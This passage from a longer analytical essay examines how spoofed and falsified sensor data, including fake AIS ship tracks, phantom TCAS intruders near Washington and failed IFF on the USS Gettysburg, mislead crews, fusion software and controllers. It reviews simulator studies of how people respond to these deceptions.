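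Official guidance still sensibly relies on cross-checking. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told the maritime sector to review its contingency plans and avoid depending entirely on GPS (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026). Admiralty (2025), the British chart publisher, gives crews four checks. The last column below combines the institute's warning with some ordinary limits of each method.

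| Check | What a false satellite position looks like | When the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take bearings on landmarks or buoys | The bearings cross somewhere else on the chart | Nothing suitable is in sight |
| Lay the radar picture over the electronic chart | The coast on the radar does not line up with the coast on the chart | The radar itself depends on satellite signals, or no land is in range |
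| Calculate the position from course, speed and time | The ship has apparently travelled too far or in the wrong direction | The speed log takes its speed from the satellite receiver |
| Compare the measured depth with the charted depth | The water is too deep or too shallow | The seabed is flat |

The radar overlay can also help a crew work out whose position is wrong. If a single ship's AIS symbol stands apart from its radar echo, the error probably lies with that ship. If the crew's own satellite position is wrong, every radar echo, including the coast's, shifts by the same amount. If the same interference has also shifted the neighbouring ships' reported positions equally far, their AIS symbols will line up with their echoes, and only the coast and other fixed objects will look out of place. A crew that checked only other ships would then miss the error.

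Analysts ashore have a different problem, because ships also disappear from AIS. In September 2026, Hilotin reported in *Hormuz shipping mystery* that Saudi oil loadings had risen sevenfold while visible traffic collapsed because tankers were switching AIS off. They had good reason to, since the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) warned that month that Iranian attacks and harassment in the strait continued "particularly for AIS-on vessels". In the neighbouring Gulf of Oman, where American forces were enforcing a blockade, JMIC expected ships to keep AIS on unless a security threat prevented it.

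The same advisory gives two traffic counts that cover different ships. Commercial tracking data showed fewer than ten ships a day passing through the strait, while American naval data showed about 30. According to a note, the naval figure includes only transits that American forces assisted, and the commercial figure includes only larger cargo ships that passed without such help. The difference between the counts therefore doesn't indicate whether either was wrong.

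*Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report on gCaptain, describes a huge Iranian oil tanker that may not exist. The Khat Shekan, whose name means "Line Breaker", appeared on some tracking sites on a Sunday in November 2026, apparently leaving the Gulf. By Monday it seemed to have passed the American blockade, which no Iranian tanker had done since July.

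Analysts doubted the tanker mostly because it had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for life, and no record of any earlier voyage. Several other tracking services did not show it, and MarineTraffic concluded that somebody was spoofing AIS. These checks are good evidence that the identity was invented, but they cannot rule out a real tanker at that position under a made-up name, since ships carrying sanctioned oil had previously borrowed the identities of scrapped ones. A satellite image of the reported position, of the kind Bergman used, could show whether a tanker was there.

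### What merging does with a disagreement

Bergman compared a broadcast with a radar image to look for a mismatch, which is a slow form of sensor fusion. Fusion software on a ship or in an operations centre can do the same within seconds. But software built to produce one symbol per object has to reconcile the sources, which may remove the mismatch that an operator needed to see.

Take a ship whose AIS claims an accuracy of 10 metres, tracked by a radar with a typical error of 100 metres. The two positions are 290 metres apart. That is 2.9 times the expected error of the difference, so a rule that accepts matches up to three times the expected error will treat them as one ship. The usual formula then weights each source by the inverse square of its error:

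weight of AIS = 100² ÷ (100² + 10²) = 99%

The merged symbol appears 3 metres from the broadcast position and 287 metres from where the radar detected the ship, with a calculated error of 10 metres. Fusion gave more weight to the broadcast, the less reliable source, because its stated accuracy was higher. The operator sees a precise-looking symbol that two sensors apparently support.

One mismatch of this size can happen by chance, but a persistent one is much more suspicious. Averaging 25 independent radar measurements reduces the expected error to about 20 metres, so a steady gap of 290 metres is more than 14 times that error. A misaligned radar could also produce a steady gap, but it would shift the measured positions of other ships in the same direction. The software therefore has the data it needs to raise a warning, provided it keeps a record of the gap after calculating the merged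 position.

Some systems instead take the position from radar and the name from AIS. This prevents a false broadcast from moving the symbol, but it can make a false name look better supported than it is. Bateman describes a ship wanted by Interpol for illegal fishing that disguised itself by transmitting other ships' identifiers. The Indonesian navy caught it using its broadcast position, which was still accurate. Radar would have confirmed that position without showing that the name was false.

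Calatrava and colleagues show that a network of sensors can track an object well and still lose its identity. In their simulation, an adversary controls the messages from one of three sensors. In the attack, which they call label hijacking, the network keeps tracking a real object but under a new label, while a second object acquires the first one's identity. An officer watching the second object's symbol would see a continuous track with a long, unsuspicious history, most of which belonged to the first object.

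In one version of the deception, the false data included a jump that no physical object could have made. The network accepted it because its software matched tracks by the distance between them and did not check whether the movement was possible. In a second version, the false data showed smooth movement that would have passed such a check. The network's count of objects was briefly too low in the first version and too high in the second. An attentive operator might notice the wrong count with two objects on the display, but would be unlikely to notice it with two hundred.

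In this small demonstration, the network tracked only two objects, and Calatrava and colleagues show the identity transfer in a single run of each version. They repeated the simulation 100 times to measure tracking errors and object counts, but do not report how often the transfer succeeded. The deception also depended on the first object spending time out of view of the honest sensors. An identity that has survived a gap in coverage is therefore worth rechecking, much as the number 4474 was on the Vincennes.

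Tests of tracking software under deception mostly measure only how far the calculated tracks stray from the true ones. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) added false radar detections to simulated drone flights and compared software that gives each track its nearest detection with software that blends all nearby detections, weighted by their probability. Errors ranged from 66 to 77 metres. The nearest-detection method did better against detections with no drone behind them, and blending did better when the false data gradually shifted a real drone's apparent position.

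Those differences may not mean much. The scenario had only four objects, one of them stationary, and the results table omits both the variation between runs and the error without deception. The table's overall average of 76.24 metres is impossible because it is higher than either method's average; the six results average about 72.3 metres. Le and Le describe a fusion centre that would issue a warning when sensors disagreed, but their results cover only the radar tracking. Error in metres is also a poor measure of deception, because a track of a nonexistent aircraft has no true position to compare it with, and a track with the wrong identity can still show the correct position.

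Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on cars' perception and found that only a few examined fusion, even though manufacturers rely on it for protection. When they simulated a coordinated attack on two types of sensor, the fused system detected a phantom object with high confidence. Adding sensors therefore protects only against an adversary who cannot deceive them all, and only if the software reports when the sensors disagree.

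### What an operator would need to see

The false warship tracks, the interference in the Gulf and the label hijacking experiment suggest that a fused display should make four things available for each track.

The display should show which sensors support a track's position and which support its identity. It should group feeds that share a source, so that three websites repeating one shore station count once. For a merged track, it should also show how far apart the positions its sensors report are.

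**Sensors that should detect the ship but do not.** Satellites had received none of the suspect warship messages, and a display listing only the sensors that had reported would not have shown this. A missing detection is stronger evidence against a track when the sensor was more likely to detect a real ship. Suppose a track has a 50% chance of being real. If a working radar would detect a ship of that size at that spot 95% of the time but detects nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If rough seas have cut the detection rate to 40%, the chance is still about 38%. If a headland blocks the radar's view of the spot, the chance stays at 50%. The display therefore needs a map of what each sensor can currently cover, or it will present a sensor that could not have detected the ship as evidence against the track.

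A merged symbol looks current as long as any sensor is updating it. The radar may have detected the ship four seconds ago, while the ship's name comes from a broadcast 50 minutes old. The European track format already includes the age of each report, so some workstations already receive this data and would only need to show it to operators.

The record should show when a track's identity changed, including new labels, new track numbers, merges, splits and gaps in coverage, with the time and reason for each. With such a record, the crew of the Vincennes would have seen that the airliner's track number had changed to 4131. The record alone would not reveal a hijacked label, because the software would have recorded no change on the track that acquired the stolen identity. But it could show that the track had crossed a gap in coverage or merged with another just before.

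Showing all this beside every symbol would make the display unreadable, so most of it would have to stay hidden until an operator selected a track or the software raised a flag. Most of those flags could be false. If 500 ships are on the screen and two are fabricated, a flag that catches both but also marks 4% of the genuine ships gives the operator 22 flags, of which two are correct. If jamming makes the positions of 60% of the genuine ships disagree with radar, there are about 300 flags, and still only two are correct. In the Gulf in 2026, a simple warning of disagreement would have been least useful where deception was most likely. A flag for an AIS track that has no radar echo, despite being in clear view of a working radar, would be more selective, because jamming a real ship's receiver does not remove its echo.

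Operator tests support these proposals only indirectly. The Navy's prototype after the Vincennes incident displayed a track's history, but its trial did not isolate the effect of showing it, and the published accounts do not mention fabricated sensor data. McGuirl and Sarter's confidence display helped pilots, but a confidence score does not show which sensor has stopped reporting. Calatrava and colleagues, like Le and Le, tested software without operators.

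A useful trial would give watch teams the same mixture of genuine, faulty and fabricated tracks, with and without the four items, and count both the genuine tracks they rejected and the fabricated ones they accepted. It would also need some deceptions that reach every sensor on the list, to test whether a full set of sources makes officers stop looking.

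## Pilots and controllers shown aircraft that were not there

On the morning of 1 March 2025, airliners descending along the Potomac River towards Washington National Airport received urgent instructions from their traffic alert and collision avoidance systems (TCAS) to avoid an aircraft that nobody could find. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether one is getting too close. The crews were about 1,200 feet up and had seconds to react, whereas people who saw false warships on a public map had time to look for a webcam or a satellite image.

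TCAS first issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew that another aircraft is near. If that aircraft comes closer, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or hold vertical speed.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the morning in *Unknown Target* from recorded radio calls and the messages that aircraft broadcast automatically when TCAS gives an order. Between 6:09 and 9:10 a.m., eight crews reported orders to descend, and others received only warnings. Three of the eight broke off their landings. TCAS typically placed the intruder about 370 metres away, and 106 of the 110 messages gave it the same altitude. AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* quotes one crew telling controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us".

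The crews who looked for the aircraft saw nothing, although the tower had cleared at least two flights for a visual approach, which requires visibility of three nautical miles. The tower told one crew that it had "no known traffic" between them and the airfield, and it began telling arriving crews what earlier ones had reported. But an alert at that airport was easy to believe because an army helicopter and an airliner had collided nearby a month earlier, killing 67 people.

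### Why crews obey before they check

An airliner on approach flies at roughly 80 metres a second, so it covers 370 metres in less than five seconds. A pilot who first searches the sky for the other aircraft, or asks the tower about it, may use up all of that time. In cloud or at night, the pilot may see nothing even when the aircraft is real.

Pilots also need to follow TCAS instructions because the other crew may be following them too. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The cargo crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The Russian crew's TCAS instructed them to climb, but they descended because a controller had told them to. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. Pilots must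 therefore follow TCAS even when it contradicts air traffic control.

Under the rule, a crew must rely on the system even when it doesn't trust it. The crew has to obey an order it is almost certain is false, and checks with the tower only after the manoeuvre. In Washington, that check would have settled the matter. The rule is sensible for a system that is nearly always right about the danger, but it also lets anyone who can insert a false aircraft into the system make a real aircraft change course or altitude.

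### Interference or injection

At a Senate hearing that March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy. According to Fortune (2025), he said they had tested counter-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned them against it. The FAA's acting head confirmed the warning. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied doing any such testing that day.

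In a letter of 14 April, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior minority members of the transportation and homeland security committees of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), described what they had learned from an FAA briefing. They wrote that the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a certain frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies, and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without notice. Larsen and Thompson asked whether this was a test or a response to a possible drone. If it was a response, the Secret Service could have caused the alerts and still truthfully deny testing.

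The letter reports ten orders in the first week of March, some of them to Coast Guard aircraft. Longo and colleagues found eight, all to airline flights on one morning. The two counts probably cover different aircraft or days.

Longo and colleagues argue that somebody injected the intruder deliberately. They rule out broken equipment because eight aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, were unlikely to develop the same fault in the same three hours. They then draw a circle around each aircraft, with a radius equal to the distance its system measured to the intruder. The circles did not cross at one point, as they would have for a fixed object, so the intruder must have either moved along with each airliner in turn or given false distances. A real aircraft that close would have been visible, and a drone would have had to match the speed of one airliner after another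 while holding a constant altitude. That leaves a transmitter on the ground whose replies made it seem nearer than it was. Longo and colleagues built a device that produced this effect in a shielded enclosure, and they narrowed the likely location of the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres.

The constant altitude is the hardest detail to explain as stray noise, though 110 messages from eight encounters are not 110 independent observations. This is evidence about what the transmitter did, and it does not establish that anybody meant to alarm airline crews. Longo and colleagues say that a counter-drone system might inject false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected zone, so their reconstruction is compatible with the FAA's finding. The Secret Service's equipment is the most likely source, but it is not known whether it produced the phantom by design or as a by-product. Longo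 and colleagues use the term "cyber-attack", which suggests a hostile outsider, but there is no evidence of one.

They note that neither the FAA nor the accident investigators had published an explanation when they wrote their paper. In February 2026, Shepardson's Reuters report *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* still attributed the alerts to Secret Service and Navy testing, citing the FAA and Cruz.

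Whether the intruder was a false track or a fabricated one depends on that answer. Either way, the pilots would have seen the same symbol and heard the same spoken order.

### Ten false alerts in one flight

Most of the Washington crews were shown the false aircraft once, on the way in to land. In an experiment at Oxford, described in *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how pilots respond to repeated false aircraft. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew a half-hour route in a simulator while up to ten false aircraft approached, one after another. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber-attacks on aircraft, but not which systems would go wrong or when.

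All but one obeyed every order for as long as they left the system fully on. On average, those who then switched to warnings only had received 4.5 orders, each of which could mean a steep climb or descent. Smith and colleagues had expected three or four. Some pilots later turned the system off altogether, on average after another 2.8 warnings, and two went straight from full alerts to off. The 30 pilots finished the flight like this:

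| Final setting | What TCAS still did | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Full alerts | Warned of traffic and gave orders | 4 |
| Warnings only | Warned of traffic but gave no orders | 15 |
| Standby | Did not look for traffic at all | 11 |

Of the four who left it fully on, three suspected that the aircraft were false but thought it too risky to lower the setting. The fourth did not know that the simulator allowed pilots to lower it. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false aircraft, such as climbing above their planned altitude. Some turned back to the airport they had left (two according to the paper's results table, four according to its discussion).

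Most pilots worked out that the aircraft were not real. They noticed that the intruders behaved oddly and that controllers could not see them, and some said that a working pilot gets at most one such order a year. But they had no checklist for a collision system that keeps raising false alarms. Afterwards, 28 of the 30 said the attack had made the flight less safe, and 29 felt at least some distrust of TCAS. Twenty-two said they would not trust it later in the same flight, and 4 said they would. One described a "crying wolf" effect, in which he might stop believing the system but would still have to act on it.

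Each pilot flew alone at a desk, with a gaming computer and generic controls. Eight felt that the set-up limited them heavily, and many of those eight missed having a second crew member to talk to the controller while they flew. All 30 still said they would have done the same in a real aircraft.

### What a pilot gives up by switching off

The pilots who turned TCAS off were right that the ten aircraft they had been shown were not there. Suppose a pilot makes 500 flights and gets one genuine order a year. On a flight with ten false orders, the odds that any particular order is genuine are then about 1 to 5,000. Disbelieving the orders on such a flight is good calibration, and obeying them can do harm, since a sudden climb or dive can injure people who are not strapped in.

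But if the attack leads a crew to switch off the collision-avoidance system, they also lose its genuine orders, even after the phantoms stop. The attack also makes a genuine order more likely, because after four or five forced climbs and descents the aircraft is no longer where the controllers planned it to be, its crew is distracted, and its manoeuvres may have triggered alerts on other aircraft. Smith and colleagues mention a Delta Air Lines flight that took off in 2011 with its transponder inactive and came close to three other aircraft in the ten minutes before anyone noticed. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil, partly because a failing transponder had not passed on collision-avoidance messages.

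The middle setting removes less protection. The crew still see and hear that traffic is near, but they must find it and decide which way to go, and their system no longer coordinates manoeuvres with the other aircraft's. The experiment used only fake intruders, so it could not measure how many pilots would have missed a real one at either setting.

The same 30 pilots also faced two other deceptions, and they coped best when they had another source of guidance. In one, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway led them too high. No alarm sounded, but 26 of the 30 broke off their first approach, on average about 930 feet above the ground, when many could compare the beam with the coloured lights beside the runway. They then landed by other means, such as satellite navigation, a controller's radar guidance or their own eyes. Eight kept using the landing system's left-right guidance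 and dropped only the vertical guidance, which had misled them. Lee and See call this kind of selective trust functional specificity, and it was possible here because the pilots had a second source.

In the other, a "Pull up" alarm sounded when the aircraft was about 500 feet above flat ground. Twenty pilots climbed away, as they were trained to. On the next approach, eight of them landed with the alarm sounding and eleven switched it off. Many said they were sure of their position, and the weather was good. A crew flying in cloud among mountains would have much less reason to be sure, and would need the alarm more.

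### Warning pilots that an attack is possible

Telling the crew what is happening might remove some of the confusion. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) tested such a warning with 22 pilots, one of whom was later excluded. The pilots thought the study was about cockpit design. They flew by hand towards a radio beacon and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before it. For half of them, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round when the aircraft was still 8 miles away, as if they had just flown over the beacon. A pilot who trusted the needle would turn too early, but could have checked it against other beacons.

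Each pilot flew the approach once without a warning and once after a controller had said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack". These are the numbers who turned at the right place:

| | Needle falsified | Needle working normally |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| Warning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

With the warning, pilots made three more correct turns when it was true and three fewer when it was false. Neither difference is statistically significant with so few pilots. Taken at face value, the figures show that the warning raised success by 30 percentage points in an attack and lowered it by 27 when there was none. If a wrong turn is equally harmful in both cases, the warning helps on average only when the chance of an attack is above about 48%, so a controller who passes on every vague suspicion would do more harm than good.

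The pilots' eye movements suggest why. On a normal approach they spent 60% of their viewing time on the instruments for speed, height and attitude. After a false warning this fell to 39%, nearly as low as the 35% during an attack without a warning. The message prompted them to check without specifying what to check, and it distracted them from flying. Afterwards the pilots said they would have liked to know which systems were affected, but they could not ask because the controller had forbidden further radio calls. In Washington the tower could say there was no traffic in a particular place, which is far more useful than a general alarm.

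Pilots who experienced the false needle without a warning rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 3.95 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for those whose needle worked. The warning did not reliably prevent this loss of trust. A single false warning did not significantly lower trust, but Gontar and colleagues expected that repeated ones would. The groups were poorly matched in experience, with pilots in the attack group averaging about 6,100 flying hours and the others about 950. This makes the attack group's mistakes harder to blame on inexperience.

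Pilots who haven't been told about an attack tend to suspect a fault. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false navigation data on three short flights. All of them seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. They took about 47 seconds on average to react; beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most advanced students 42. More experienced students reacted faster and had fewer dangerous reactions, but their experience did not lead them to the correct diagnosis.

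A pilot who mistakes a falsified instrument for a broken one may still respond correctly by using another. The mistake matters when the backup depends on the same signal, or when the fault procedure is itself dangerous. On one of the three flights, the indicated airspeed dropped to zero shortly after take-off, and Durieux and colleagues describe steep dives to regain speed among the hazardous reactions. Real GPS interference would be unlikely to produce that reading, since aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, so the test is better evidence of reactions to surprise than of reactions to GPS interference. The simulator also could not falsify the moving map, so students who looked at it could still see their true position.

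### A false aircraft near a drone

Drone operators face a similar choice with less training and no one on board to protect. For a master's thesis in Tallinn, *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones*, Alhaddad (2021) had 50 people fly a simulated drone carrying an organ to a hospital, knowing that a delay might kill the patient. Most were students, and 39 had no flying experience. Three and a half minutes after take-off, they received a message that an aircraft was approaching and that they should land immediately. The message appeared twice more, 30 seconds apart.

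Of the 41 people in the final analysis, 15 landed after the first message, 5 landed after the second, and 21 flew on to the hospital. Alhaddad excluded eight others who said the exercise was too unrealistic to show what they would really do. All eight had flown on, so including them raises the share who ignored the messages from 51% to 59%.

People who landed said they were following the system's instruction or feared a collision. Those who flew on said the delivery mattered more, or that the drone's camera showed no other aircraft. The camera was an independent source, as the runway lights were for the Oxford pilots, but a weaker one, because it would not show an aircraft approaching from behind or above.

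The 21 participants who flew on did not necessarily see through the deception. Someone who thought the delivery was worth the risk would have flown on even if the aircraft were real, and Alhaddad never showed participants a real one. The experiment therefore measures how readily people obey a warning, not whether they can tell a true warning from a false one. All 17 Estonians landed, but only 3 of the 24 participants from other countries did, and nobody has explained the difference. Flying experience had no visible effect, but one would have been hard to detect with so few experienced participants.

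### Training controllers on six kinds of false data

None of these studies trained anyone and then tested them again. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, did, with eight Swedish air traffic controllers who had between 1 and 35 years of experience. Controllers increasingly rely on the positions that aircraft broadcast, which are as open to falsification as those of ships on AIS. In a simulator, the controllers had to report six kinds of false data and name each one:

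| What the controller saw | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| An aircraft that ignored instructions | A failed radio |
| Altitude and speed that were wrong from time to time | A faulty transponder |
| An aircraft that stood still for 3 to 15 seconds | A delay in the data |
| An invalid or emergency code | A pilot's mistake, or a real emergency |
| A turn that nobody had ordered | A pilot's mistake, or avoidance of weather |
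| Two aircraft with the same identity | A duplicated track |

The task is hard because a controller would have to rule out the ordinary causes in the second column. No airliner can stop in mid-air, so the third sign proves that the data are wrong, but not that anyone falsified them. The other signs could all come from a real aircraft that needs help. One participant pointed out that controllers have equipment at work that helps them tell a pilot's error from an attack, and that the simulator lacked it.

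Each controller completed three 25-minute runs, the first for practice. Before the second, they had a short briefing on the six kinds of attack, and before the third, they watched an animated video showing how each would look. A correct report within a minute earned 100 points, falling to 50 for slower ones, while a wrong report or none within eight minutes lost 100. Hagl and colleagues then adjusted the points for difficulty and divided by the number of attacks.

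The mean score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third. Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the change is statistically significant. Every score in both runs was negative, and the best was −8.

The scoring largely guarantees a result this poor. The adjustment multiplied the reward for a correct report by the share of such attacks that went undetected, and the penalty for a failure by the share detected. If controllers detect 80% of duplicate aircraft, for example, a prompt correct report earns 20 points and a miss loses 80. Eight prompt correct reports and two misses then add up to zero, and any slow answer brings the total below zero. If the shares come from the same eight controllers, the group cannot score above zero however good it is.

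Controllers could lose at most 100 points for a missed attack, so misses alone cannot explain an average of −391 per attack. Either the controllers made several wrong reports for each real attack, or the published figures were calculated differently from the method described. If they made many wrong reports, they may have improved simply by reporting less. Hagl and colleagues do not give the number of attacks detected or of genuine aircraft wrongly reported, both of which are needed to calculate the signal detection measures. The single score also combines accuracy with speed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the controllers learned to recognise false data, to check faster or to hold back when unsure.

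The study also can't show that the video caused the gain, because no control group did a third run without it. Hagl and colleagues say the gain may come from practice, the video or both. Participants were new to the simulator, which used typed commands instead of radio calls, so they would probably have done better on a second measured run anyway. The biggest gains, of more than 300 points, were among people who had done especially badly the first time, which often happens when scores depend partly on luck. The simulator also chose the attacks at random, so no two runs were equally hard.

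Even a real gain might not carry over to work. In the simulator, 30% to 40% of aircraft were under attack, and a controller who expects that rate is right to be suspicious of every oddity. On an ordinary shift the rate is close to zero, so the same controller would be suspicious almost entirely of real aircraft. One participant said it was difficult to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens. The controllers' confidence that they had identified false aircraft rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is not a significant change and may be appropriate given their scores.

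### What crews could practise, and what the ground can see

In the Oxford study, all 30 pilots called the scenarios useful and 28 thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, though answering to the experimenter may have made them more favourable. Some warned that careless training would teach pilots to ignore their systems. An exercise with only phantom aircraft would do that. A better one would include a real intruder among the phantoms and fail any crew that had already turned TCAS off. Crews could also practise a fixed response in which they obey the TCAS order, report it and ask what the controller can see. If the orders kept coming with nothing there, they could reduce TCAS to warnings only, but not turn it off. Smith and colleagues want fault procedures extended in this direction, but none of these studies tested such a drill.

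Gontar and colleagues recommend training in general decision-making for unexpected events, since no course can cover every possible attack. The Berlin experiments with a failing aid give some reason to doubt that this is enough, because students who had learned about one kind of failure were still misled by another. The experiments support specific practice for the deceptions that instructors can foresee, which now include false traffic.

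Controllers may be better placed than pilots to recognise a phantom aircraft. Each crew near Washington had only one or a few orders to judge by, while the tower heard eight crews report orders in the same short stretch of the approach, with no matching radar echo. Longo and colleagues propose software that combines the details aircraft already broadcast with each order, so that controllers can see whether a single transmitter explains them all. They calculate that two encounters would have been enough to roughly locate the source within an hour of the first alert. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter, and its typical error in simulations was 855 metres.

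The FAA is looking for technology to detect and locate radio interference across American airspace, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System*. In November 2026, five US departments agreed on a shared process for testing and deploying counter-drone systems, with reviews to protect civil aviation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment*.

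Even if the next crew knew about the phantom, they would still have to follow the order to descend, because a real aircraft might be near it. Until somebody turns the transmitter off, controllers can only reroute arrivals or stop them. The FAA briefly closed El Paso airport in February 2026 over another counter-drone test, this time of a laser, which shows that it will stop traffic when it doubts that flying is safe. If it did the same for every phantom, an adversary could close an airport even if no pilot was deceived for more than a few seconds.

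## The USS Gettysburg and the Gulf shootdowns, 2024 to 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea mistook two F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The ship's screens showed real aircraft from its own group, unlike the nonexistent aircraft that airline crews near Washington were ordered to avoid, but did not label them as friendly.

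The Navy released its heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. The equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night.

### The hours before the ship fired

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier and its escorts. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days earlier and had operated with it on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Its crew took no part in planning that evening's air strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's defence plan never reached all the units involved.

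Most of the times below also come from Air Force Times. They are in UTC, so the date is still 21 December.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman's aircraft left to attack Houthi forces in Yemen |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, was down |
| During the evening | The Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence |
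| Before 23:25 | The jets returned. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fired two missiles. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | Until about this time, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to cease fire |

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

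The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. The jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out and the missile exploded in the water, but they could not have seen whether anyone on the ship had intervened. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

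### How the friendly labels disappeared

A cruiser's display can show a returning F/A-18 as friendly based on information from several sources. The aircraft answers the ship's IFF query and reports its own position and identity over Link 16. The ship can also receive information about the aircraft through the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

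None of these was dependable. Several sailors told investigators that IFF failed often and in different ways. TWZ quotes a list that includes "stale IFF video", missing replies in mode 5 (an encrypted military mode), and replies that the system did not match to CEC tracks. A stale reply can leave a friendly mark where an aircraft used to be, and a failed match leaves a friendly aircraft unmarked even though it answered correctly.

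Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired. But the investigators also listed a problem with the messages aircraft send to report their own positions, so a working link did not guarantee that those messages got through. A crew that saw the link restored could easily have assumed that the friendly labels were restored too.

Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, which affected track reporting, identification and mutual tracking, according to Business Insider. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account that predates the report's release, says that CEC was down altogether. It also says that an operator recognised one jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that the message got stuck in the computer system.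 Neither claim has been officially confirmed.

The ship's radar picture was also incomplete. The crew had reduced radar coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. If the jets were in the affected area, they might have first appeared as new tracks close to the ship, much as a low-flying missile does.

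TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg as the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included its air defence equipment. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and existed "across the board", not only on cruisers.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch team, unaware of the IFF malfunction, took over the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The jets appeared on the team's screens as unknown contacts.

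Several sailors described frequent IFF failures, while the investigators also blamed a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Both can be true, because a sailor can know that a system often fails and still assume that it is working now, especially if the last team didn't mention a failure.

### What a missing reply is worth

For IFF to produce a friendly symbol, the ship must send a query, the aircraft's transponder must answer, and the ship must receive the answer, match it to the right track and display it. If any step fails, the aircraft appears without a friendly symbol, as does a missile, which has no transponder.

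Even an expert cannot tell from the missing label whether the failure is on the aircraft or the ship. Investigators found the faults on the ship, but shortly after the shootdown, the American Homefront Project (2025) had raised the possibility of a malfunction on board the aircraft. That was a reasonable guess, since a failed transponder was probably why a British Tornado sent no friendly reply in 2003.

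An example with invented numbers shows how much the state of the equipment matters. Suppose there is one missile for every ten friendly aircraft near the carrier, and working IFF gets a reply from 98% of the aircraft and never from a missile.

| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly aircraft with no reply | Likelihood ratio for a missile | Chance that an unmarked contact is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
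| Working | 2% | 50 | 83% |
| Failing 30% of the time | 31% | 3.2 | 24% |
| Not working | 100% | 1 | 9% |

The contact looks the same on the screen in all three cases. If the crew also expects a position report over Link 16, and Link 16 works equally well and fails independently, the absence of both signals raises the chance of a missile to 99.6%. If both systems are down, the chance stays at 9%. A crew that wrongly believes both are working would be almost certain the contact is a missile, when it is actually ten times as likely to be a friend as a missile.

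The crew's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made this worse, because it made a missile seem more likely from the start. If they thought an unmarked contact was ten times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft before considering IFF, learning that IFF was down would still leave them 91% sure it was a missile. To correct that error, they needed to know how many aircraft were still in the air.

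### Signs that the jets were friendly

According to investigators quoted in The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the contacts were friendly. One was on another screen in the strike group, where the group's lawyer saw "blue tracks" at 23:25 on what the group had taken for a cruise missile, according to Air Force Times. Blue usually marks friendly forces. At least one display therefore showed the right identity at about the time of the first shot, though this does not establish whether it had done so early enough to prevent the shot.

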